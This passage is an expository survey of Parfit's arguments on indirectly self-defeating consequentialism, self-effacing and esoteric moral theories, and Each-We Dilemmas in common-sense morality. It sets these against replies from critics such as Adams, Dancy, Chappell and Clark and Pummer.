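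In an endnote, Parfit compares Clare's situation with a simpler case. Suppose that it is always wrong to fail to save a life, and someone can save either of two people but not both. That person would act wrongly whatever they did, and Parfit thinks we can reasonably reject the principle for that reason. He thinks Clare's case is different because a fact about human motives makes it impossible for her to avoid wrongdoing. He adds that some opponents of consequentialism, such as Thomas Nagel, believe in moral tragedies, in which every option is wrong.

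For readers who are still not satisfied, Parfit offers a revised version of C. Suppose we cannot always avoid making the outcome worse except by making it worse in some other way. On the revised version, an act that makes the outcome worse is wrong only if we could have avoided it without this other bad effect. He says that this makes little difference in practice, since Clare could often have acted like a pure do-gooder without becoming one. But it leaves unclear which of her acts are wrong, because she could perhaps have avoided any one of them, but not all of them.

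### My Moral Corruption

One might appeal to a principle that Parfit calls (G4) to deny that Clare's act is wrong. According to (G4), if I ought to cause myself to have a motive, and it would be wrong to cause myself to lose it, I cannot be acting wrongly when I act on it. This is the moral counterpart of the principle about rationality that he rejects in the case of the armed robber.

His counterexample is a case he calls My Moral Corruption. A criminal I once exposed wants revenge. He will have my children killed unless I let him film me in some obscene act. He could later use the film to wreck my public career, and I know that I would help him commit minor crimes to save it. I could free myself by giving up my career, but he has threatened to have my children killed if I do. If I merely refuse to help with his crimes, he will release the film and leave my children alone.

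I ought to let him make the film, although this will make me disposed to help him, and it would be wrong to rid myself of this disposition by giving up my career. But I act wrongly when I help him, because I am only protecting my career. Parfit expects most people who reject C to agree. Those who do cannot object to C by claiming that no acceptable theory could require us to make ourselves act wrongly.

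The case refutes (G4), but it also casts doubt on Clare's view that acting on a motive that it would be wrong to lose is enough to make her blameless. I too act on such a motive when I help the criminal, and I hardly seem blameless.

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, makes this point with a more extreme example. An evil demon will torture everyone forever unless you take a pill that makes you want other people to suffer, and he will do the same if you lose this desire. You ought to take the pill. But if you then hurt someone because you enjoy seeing them suffer, your act is malicious and deserves disapproval. Chappell thinks a better defence of Clare is that her love aims at something good, her child's wellbeing, even if she gives it too much weight. This would explain why she deserves less blame, but perhaps not why she deserves none. To defend the claim that she deserves none, he suggests,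 we might have to give up impartiality and say that she makes no moral mistake.

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) asks what it could mean to call an act morally wrong if the agent is fully responsible yet ought to feel no remorse. If it means only that another act would have had better results, C becomes true by definition, and Adams finds the definition implausible. Parfit answers that C breaks the link between wrongness and blame only in special cases. But he also says that we ought to blame people for subjective wrongness, which depends on what they believe or ought to believe. And Clare says that she should not even intend to avoid such acts in future. It's hard to see what she adds by calling her act wrong, beyond saying that it made the outcome worse.

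C may also give wrongdoing too little weight, since it treats avoiding wrongdoing as a mere means. Suppose that X, who is about to die, intends to murder Y as his last act, while Z will die in a forest fire unless I rescue him. I can try either to dissuade X or to save Z. If I am slightly more likely to succeed in saving Z, many people would say that I should try to do that. This suggests that a murder is not in itself a worse outcome than an accidental death. Those who disagree can still accept C, since a consequentialist may count wrongdoing as bad in itself, and could even agree with Cardinal Newman that a single venial sin is worse than extreme agony for all mankind.

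### Is indirect self-defeat really harmless?

In "Parfit and Indirectly Self-Defeating Theories", published in his edited volume *Reading Parfit* (1997), Jonathan Dancy rejects Parfit's conclusion. According to a review of the volume by Miguens (1999), Dancy holds that an indirectly self-defeating theory really does refute itself. He objects that C recommends certain acts and also implies that we should not do them, which no moral theory can do. The volume was meant to include Parfit's replies, but they grew too long.

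Parfit's example My Moral Corruption suggests how C can recommend that Clare keep her love without recommending everything she does because of it. In the example, Parfit ought to let his enemy make the film, even though he foresees that he will commit crimes as a result. It does not follow that he ought to commit them.

Dancy's objection is stronger against the disposition not to kill, because that disposition is valuable mainly for the acts it produces. If I refrain from killing when I believe that killing would be better, then according to C my restraint is wrong, even though I should have the disposition that led to it. But if I know that people often deceive themselves about killing, I should distrust my belief. The expected outcome may then be better if I do not kill, in which case C directly implies that I should not. The conflict remains only when I have good reason to trust my belief.

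In *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008), Eric Wiland also opposes Parfit. He argues that consequentialists cannot simply adopt other people's ways of making decisions. They would have to choose a way of deciding by its apparent consequences, just as they previously chose acts, and they could make the same errors again. This is a serious practical difficulty. But we may judge a general policy about killing more accurately in advance than we judge a particular killing when we want someone dead.

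### Theories that recommend disbelief in themselves

It might be better if we changed our moral beliefs as well as our motives. We might steal less, for example, if we thought stealing wrong in itself and felt remorse whenever we stole. If such effects were common enough, C would be *self-effacing*, meaning that it would imply that we should believe some other theory. That theory would probably be an improved version of Common-Sense Morality that would demand much more of the rich. We might have to use hypnosis to acquire the new beliefs, and then forget why we had done so.

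Parfit doubts that C is wholly self-effacing. If nobody believed C, nobody would think of revising the new morality when circumstances changed, even if it had begun to make nuclear war more likely. At least a few people should therefore go on believing C and keep evidence of how the others acquired their beliefs, so that they could reveal this evidence if the new morality became disastrous. C would then be partly self-effacing and partly *esoteric*, meaning that its few believers should not enlighten everyone else.

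Henry Sidgwick accepted that morality might have to be esoteric, and thought that this opinion had better be kept secret too. Bernard Williams called such a view "Government House" consequentialism, because it treats most people like the natives of a colony. Parfit agrees that we cannot welcome this conclusion but, like Sidgwick, he denies that regret is a reason to doubt it. He adds that the few people who still believed consequentialism would need no special status, and would do nothing if all went well. This reply answers the charge of privilege better than the charge of deception, since most people would still not know why they held their moral beliefs.

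Venkatesh's distinction between individuals and groups has the odd implication that a society might have to discourage its members from accepting C, even if each member ought to accept it.

Williams also argued that a wholly self-effacing theory no longer determines how people think, and so stops being effective. Parfit replies that if we all gave up consequentialism because it required us to, our new beliefs and their good results would be lasting effects of our earlier belief in it.

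That reply assumes that we can change our beliefs. Parfit returns to people who can change neither their beliefs nor their dispositions, whom he set aside when defending S. He imagines that Satan makes belief in the best theory have effects that the theory itself counts as bad. If the theory forbids deception and coercion, Satan makes those who believe it more deceitful and coercive. It would be better if we did not believe this theory, but it would still be the best one. Parfit uses this case against (G5), the principle that if we ought to make ourselves believe that an act is wrong, then it is wrong. He thinks that if human nature made belief in C harmful, this would be as irrelevant to the truth of C as Satan's interference.

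One might answer that human nature is not an outside interference, and that a morality for human beings has to suit it. Chappell's argument does not depend on comparing human nature to an outside interference. Any sane moral theory requires us to avoid disaster, so a demon could make it self-effacing by threatening disaster if we believed it. Since some sane theory must be correct, a correct theory can be self-effacing in some possible situation. And if the truth of a moral theory does not depend on which situation is actual, a theory that is actually self-effacing can be correct.

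This argument assumes that moral theories can be true whatever the circumstances. John Rawls, by contrast, held that a moral theory is acceptable only if everyone ought to accept it and publicly acknowledge it to one another. Parfit thinks this publicity condition is plausible if morality is a social product, but not if moral theories can be straightforwardly true. He leaves open which view is right, and says the choice does not matter for his purposes because he believes that C is not self-effacing.

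Adams objects that one can accept the publicity condition and still believe in objective moral truths. A claim in nuclear physics can be true even if publishing it would be dangerous, because the claim is not about publication. But part of what we mean by calling an act morally wrong may be that people ought, in general, to discourage it publicly as wrong, and it could be objectively true that they ought to. The words "in general" allow for exceptions such as the demon's threat. If Adams is right about what "wrong" means, a theory that we ought normally to conceal would not be a theory of moral right and wrong, even if it correctly identified which acts have the best results.

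Parfit later seemed less sure that self-effacement was harmless to a moral theory. In the third volume of *On What Matters*, he suggested that if act consequentialism is self-effacing, this "might indirectly help to show that some other moral view is true". Chappell finds this puzzling, since Parfit repeats there that a view need not be true just because it would be best for people to believe it.

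## Why common-sense morality fails when everyone follows it

When two prisoners both follow the Self-interest Theory, or S, and confess, each serves ten years instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent. Some writers conclude that S fails in its own terms, and that people do better by following morality, even in self-interested terms. Parfit thinks this argument fails against S but creates a problem for those who use it while believing Common-Sense Morality, or M, because M can be self-defeating in the same way. He thinks this is a defect in a moral theory, though not in S.

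### How S survives the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose everyone in one group makes the altruistic choice in such dilemmas, while everyone in another follows the self-interest theory (S). The altruists claim that they do better even in self-interested terms. Parfit partly agrees. S gives each person the aim that his or her own life go well, whoever brings this about, so the altruists together better achieve the aims that S gives them. But each altruist does worse than he or she could have, because the selfish choice would have been better for that person whatever the others did. Parfit calls this an *Each-We Dilemma*: if each person does better in a theory's terms, all of them together do worse in those terms, and vice versa.

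S applies to everyone, but it is not meant to work well when everyone follows it, so it is not what Parfit calls a *collective* theory. If we were choosing a code to teach in schools, then according to S it would be rational to choose some version of morality. But S is a theory about what it is rational for one person to do, and the selfish choice is better for the person who makes it. S therefore does not fail in its own terms.

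However, defenders of S have to be careful about how they attack rival theories. According to the Present-aim Theory, people should do whatever will best achieve the aims they have at the time. Parfit uses his own untidiness to show how this can go wrong. At each moment he best achieves his present aims by wasting no energy on tidying, but because he never tidies, he achieves less at every later time. If this refutes the Present-aim Theory, it is hard to see why the Prisoner's Dilemma does not refute S. If defenders of S can fairly reply that their theory is not about groups, defenders of the Present-aim Theory can reply that theirs is not about whole lives.

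The practical problem remains even if S survives. A government can sometimes make the selfish choice impossible, as with unavoidable taxes, or penalize it. But it is hard to catch and fine people who fail to help strangers, and efforts to win a political solution are often worse for those who make them. Parfit therefore thinks we often need moral motives, such as trustworthiness, concern for others, or a reluctance to free-ride (benefit from other people's efforts without contributing). One might expect M to supply these motives.

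### Parents who put their own children first

Suppose you and I are strangers who cannot communicate. Each of us can save either our own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm.

| | You save your own child | You save my child |
|---|---|---|
| **I save my own child** | Both children suffer the greater harm | Mine suffers neither harm, yours suffers both |
| **I save your child** | Mine suffers both harms, yours suffers neither | Both children suffer the lesser harm |

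Whatever you do, my child suffers less if I save my own child. Your child likewise suffers less if you save yours, whatever I do. Common-sense morality (M) gives each of us the aim that our own child suffer no harm, so it requires each of us to save our own. If we both do this, both children suffer the greater harm.

Parfit rejects the objection that my aim is to protect my child *myself*. If you had a better chance of saving my child, he argues, I would be wrong to insist on making the attempt. He accepts that some benefits may matter more when they come from a parent, but the dilemma can arise here too. Each of us might be able either to make it possible to give our own child some benefit, or to make it possible for the other parent to give theirs a greater one. If we both put our own children first, each of us can do less for our own child than if we had both helped the other parent. So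 the dilemma can arise even if parental care is valuable in itself.

In the most extreme version, you and I each have four children in mortal danger. Each of us can save one of our own or three of the other's. If we both save our own, two children live when six could have. Parfit does not conclude that we should be disposed to save the other's children, because parents who could let their own child die to save three strangers might not love their children, and it is better on the whole that they do. As with Clare, the best motives sometimes lead someone to do a worse act.

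Dilemmas like this can arise wherever common-sense morality gives different people different duties. If the two prisoners leave the decision to their lawyers, and each lawyer puts their own client first, both clients serve ten years. If all governments give priority to their own citizens, the citizens of every country may be worse off. Parfit thinks that cases with only two parents are rare, but that cases with many people are as common as Prisoner's Dilemmas.

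### How many others must contribute?

Poor fishermen are overfishing a declining stock to feed their children. Each fisherman's children eat slightly better if he does not restrict his catch, whatever the others do. But if nobody restricts his catch, all the children eat much worse than if everybody does.

In an invented example, ten parents can each contribute to a public good. Each contribution takes 10 units of benefit from the parent's own child and gives 3 to each of the ten children, so it always leaves the parent's own child 7 worse off. If *n* parents contribute, each contributor's child gains 3*n* − 10, and every other child gains 3*n*.

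| Number of contributors | Gain to each contributor's child | Gain to every other child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

If M requires each parent to do what is best for his or her own child, nobody contributes, and every child gains nothing instead of a possible 20. Parfit uses *k* for the smallest number of contributors whose children do better than if nobody had contributed. Here *k* is 4.

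Parfit points out that even once there are *k* contributors, love for one's own child is not enough reason to join them. When four parents contribute, each of their children gains 2. But if one of the four withdrew, that parent's child would gain 9. Contributing is still worse for one's own child, so parents need a moral reason to do it.

Parfit therefore proposes a revised version of M, which he calls R. It makes three claims:

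- **(R1)** When M is self-defeating, we should all ideally act in the way that better achieves the aims M gives to each of us.
- **(R2)** With public goods like this one, each of us ought to contribute if we believe that there will be at least *k* contributors.
- **(R3)** More generally, when M is self-defeating, each of us ought to give no priority to our own children, clients, fellow citizens and so on, if we believe that enough others will do the same.

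(R1) assumes that everyone will comply, while (R2) and (R3) allow for some people not complying. R does not ensure the best result. If each of the ten parents expects no one else to contribute, (R2) requires nothing of them, and their children still gain nothing. In this respect R resembles C in Parfit's coordination problem. But unlike M, R does not make the bad result certain.

These rules might also seem ad hoc, since they apply only where M would otherwise be collectively self-defeating. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, replies that defenders of common-sense morality already accept many separate principles and may reasonably add another to meet a serious objection.

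### The argument for revising M

Everyone in these cases follows M, since each parent does what best achieves his or her M-given aims (the aims that parent has under M). The bad results therefore come from acts that M requires, whereas the bad effects of being a pure do-gooder come from a disposition that we should avoid according to C.

Someone who believes M might say that the results are unfortunate but that it would be wrong to avoid them, because we ought to put our own children first. Parfit replies that this assumes M, the view in question. M gives us the formal aim of avoiding wrongdoing, and we achieve that aim if M is correct. But we also have the substantive aim that our children suffer no harm, and we all achieve it less well when we all follow M. This would not cast doubt on M if achieving our substantive aims did not matter. Parfit grants that it may not matter in the case of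 trivial promises, which we ought to try to keep but may not need to regret breaking through no fault of our own. But he thinks it does matter whether our children are harmed.

Parfit thinks this argument does not assume consequentialism, because he does not claim that the total amount of harm matters. Each parent in the dilemma can regret the result for his or her own child's sake, just as each prisoner can regret his own extra years in prison without caring about the other prisoner.

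The argument also needs the premise that a moral theory must succeed collectively. Parfit thinks that most views about the nature of morality support this premise. Kantians hold that we should do only what we could rationally will everyone to do, and we could not rationally will that all parents put their own children first when this would be worse for every child, including our own. Others think of morality as a set of rules that it would be rational for members of a society to agree on, and the members would not agree on rules that are worse for all of them.

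Parfit has an argument about promises for people who have no such view. If you and I could communicate, M would require me to promise to save your child on condition that you promise to save mine. This promise would be the best thing I could do for my own child, because you would then save my child from the greater harm. M would also require us both to keep our promises. So M would require us to promise to do what it forbids when we cannot communicate. Parfit concludes that M itself comes close to requiring us to accept R.

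I don't think a believer in M has to accept this last step. When we exchange promises, your saving my child depends on my agreeing to save yours. If we cannot communicate, my saving your child does nothing for mine, so a parent can reasonably care whether we can communicate. Parfit's other argument does not depend on promises. He thinks it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each act, as in M, since an act can be wrong because of what a set of acts does together.

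Parfit also considers a simpler revision, N, which says that each of us should always try to do what best achieves everyone's M-given aims. He does not claim to have shown that we should accept N. If everyone switched from M to N, most people's M-given aims would be better achieved, but some people's would be worse achieved. He compares these people to the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and attendants and so could rationally will that nobody help strangers in distress. Telling them that the gains to others matter more assumes that morality is agent-neutral, which an argument for N would have to prove.

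### Does M already contain the revision?

Parfit first published this argument in 1979, in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, and it drew several replies in 1986. In "A Defense of Common Sense Morality", Arthur Kuflik argued in effect that M already includes what R is supposed to add. As Adams explains the point, under M the fishermen should make a concerted effort to limit their catch if they can, and once enough others are holding back, it would be unfair for any of them to make his own children free-riders.

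Parfit granted this in *Comments* (1986), his reply to critics. A version of M that lacks such a rule would still need revising. But Parfit had said self-defeat shows that we must reject or revise the moral theories most of us accept, and this does not follow if most of us already accept the rule. Kuflik's point is very plausible for the fishermen. It is less clear that ordinary morality tells me to let my child suffer to save a stranger's, even if I am sure the stranger is saving mine.

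Adams adds that Parfit simplifies the aims M gives us. A lawyer ought to advance a client's interests largely because the lawyer ought to keep faith with the client, and the lawyer also ought to respect the client's choices. So even if two lawyers could reduce both their clients' sentences by each being less loyal, it is not obvious that they would better achieve all the aims M gives them.

Parfit also says that R, unlike M, is consequentialist, because it gives us common aims. Adams doubts that R moves M far towards C, and Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, concludes that Parfit's revisions fail to bring M and C closer. The example of the ten parents supports them. If I am the only contributor, I leave my own child 7 worse off and give the other nine children a total of 27. A utilitarian version of C requires me to contribute, but R does not, because there are fewer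 than four contributors. If we add an eleventh parent whose child cannot use the public good, her contribution would leave her own child 10 worse off and give the other children a total of 30. C again requires her to contribute, but R does not apply to her, because her child gains nothing from the scheme.

Adams thinks the deepest disagreements between M and C are about cases like hers, where impartiality would be better for some people's children and worse for others'. R resolves the conflict only in the easiest cases, where cooperation benefits everyone and so no child can reasonably feel betrayed by a parent who cooperates.

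### Must a moral theory succeed collectively?

Adams has two further objections, which apply even if M is self-defeating in Parfit's sense. One is that Parfit treats every aim as an outcome to promote. A doctor may aim to do what is best for the current patient, even if this means not earning the money for equipment that would help future patients more. Adams calls this an *action-aim*. A doctor with the corresponding *outcome-aim* would try to do the best for patients over a whole career. If M gives the doctor an action-aim, a worse outcome does not show that M has failed.

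This distinction matters for a case that Hammerton takes from the philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless someone treats them. Each has a drug that will prevent one killing if they take it themselves, or two if they give it to the other. If they both treat themselves, each kills two children, but if they treat each other, each kills one. Hammerton takes the rule against killing to give each of them the aim of not killing. Both must then treat themselves, which makes M self-defeating. But if the rule forbids each act of killing without requiring people to minimise their own future killings, neither of them has to put their own treatment first.

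The objection works less well against Parfit's main cases. Parents want their children to be safe, not merely to perform protective acts, and they are usually glad if someone else does the protecting. Gruzalski says that Parfit's charge does not apply to M insofar as it concerns only rights or following rules. That still leaves the large part of morality that is about the welfare of people close to us. Mendola's *Parfit on directly collectively self-defeating moral theories* (1986), published in the same volume of *Philosophical Studies* as Gruzalski's paper, is about the same charge.

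Adams also objects to the premise that morality is a collective code. Parfit compares what would happen if everyone perfectly followed M with what would happen if everyone perfectly followed some alternative. Adams calls this constraint "implausibly romantic", because nobody will ever follow any moral theory so well. He accepts that a morality should be suitable for a society to teach and practise, so it might be a serious criticism of M if teaching it had worse results, by M's own standards, than teaching some other code. But the results of teaching a code are not the results of perfect compliance with it. Parfit is also in an awkward position here, since he allows that C could be correct even if we ought not to teach it.

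(R2) partly answers the charge of romanticism, because it specifies what people should do when some others will not comply. A fishing village could teach its members to limit their catch when enough others do, and this would be better for all their children even if a few people cheated. Parfit's argument is most convincing in cases like this, where both the harm and the remedy are realistic. It is much weaker when used to support a general requirement on what must be true under perfect compliance.

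### The hope of bringing M and C together

Parfit hoped his arguments would reduce the disagreement between M and C from both sides. Under C, we should have many of the same motives as under M, such as love for our families, and M must permit us to set aside our special obligations when they are self-defeating. He thought we might be able to combine revised versions of both in what he called the *Unified Theory*, though developing it would take at least another book.

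The greatest task for a theory that unified C and M would be to reconcile their claims about right and wrong. C implies that Clare acts wrongly when she favours her child, while M implies that she does not. Parfit suggests that believers in C could approve of a policy of acting on the best motives, and blame people only when they depart from it. Similarly, he suggests that blaming all the rich people who give the poor less than C requires would make blame ineffective, and that it might do more good to blame only those who give less than, say, a tenth of their income. C and M would then differ less about blame, though they would still differ about which acts are wrong.

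Parfit also thought that convergence might weaken moral scepticism, which draws support from deep disagreement. He quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that opponents may be "climbing the hill on the other side". In *On What Matters* (2011), he pursued this hope with different theories, arguing for what he called the Triple Theory. As Chappell explains, it holds that the best forms of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism ultimately agree. Rule consequentialism tells us to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Allan Gibbard, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, thought that a mature ethics was still far off and might take generations to formulate.

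Parfit also returned to Each-We Dilemmas in that book, and he still held that no plausible moral theory can be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson (2024) rejects this requirement in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, arguing from examples that morality and every other interesting kind of normativity are sometimes self-defeating in this way. If he is right, we cannot conclude that M needs revising merely because it is sometimes self-defeating.

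In another recent paper, *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, Clark and Pummer ask whether C is safe from these dilemmas. They discuss a case that Larry Temkin presents as a difficulty for effective altruism, whose supporters try to find and perform the acts that would do the most good. Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage, which Clark and Pummer count as a burden of 10,000. If she dives in at once, chemicals from the watch's battery will impose a burden of 1 on each of the million people who drink the water. Temkin finds it plausible that a larger total burden can be better if it falls very lightly on vastly more people. On this view, diving in at once produces the better outcome. But suppose that 30,000 rescuers each face the same choice with a different child. If they all dive in at once, each of the million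 drinkers bears a burden of 30,000. This is worse than 30,000 children each bearing a burden of 10,000, even though each rescuer did what was best.

Clark and Pummer reply that Temkin's principle conflicts with impartiality. Suppose ten people have levels of well-being from 1 to 10. The person at 10 falls to 2, and each of the others rises by 2, so the levels now run from 2 to 11. If it makes no difference who is at which level, the change is clearly an improvement. Temkin's principle implies the change is for the worse, because one person bears a large loss so that nine others can avoid small ones.

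They also argue that such dilemmas are impossible if an outcome's goodness depends only on the outcome itself, since the proof that C cannot be directly self-defeating would then hold. Temkin rejects this view and thinks an outcome's goodness can depend on what we compare it with. If he is right, consequentialists cannot rely on the proof.
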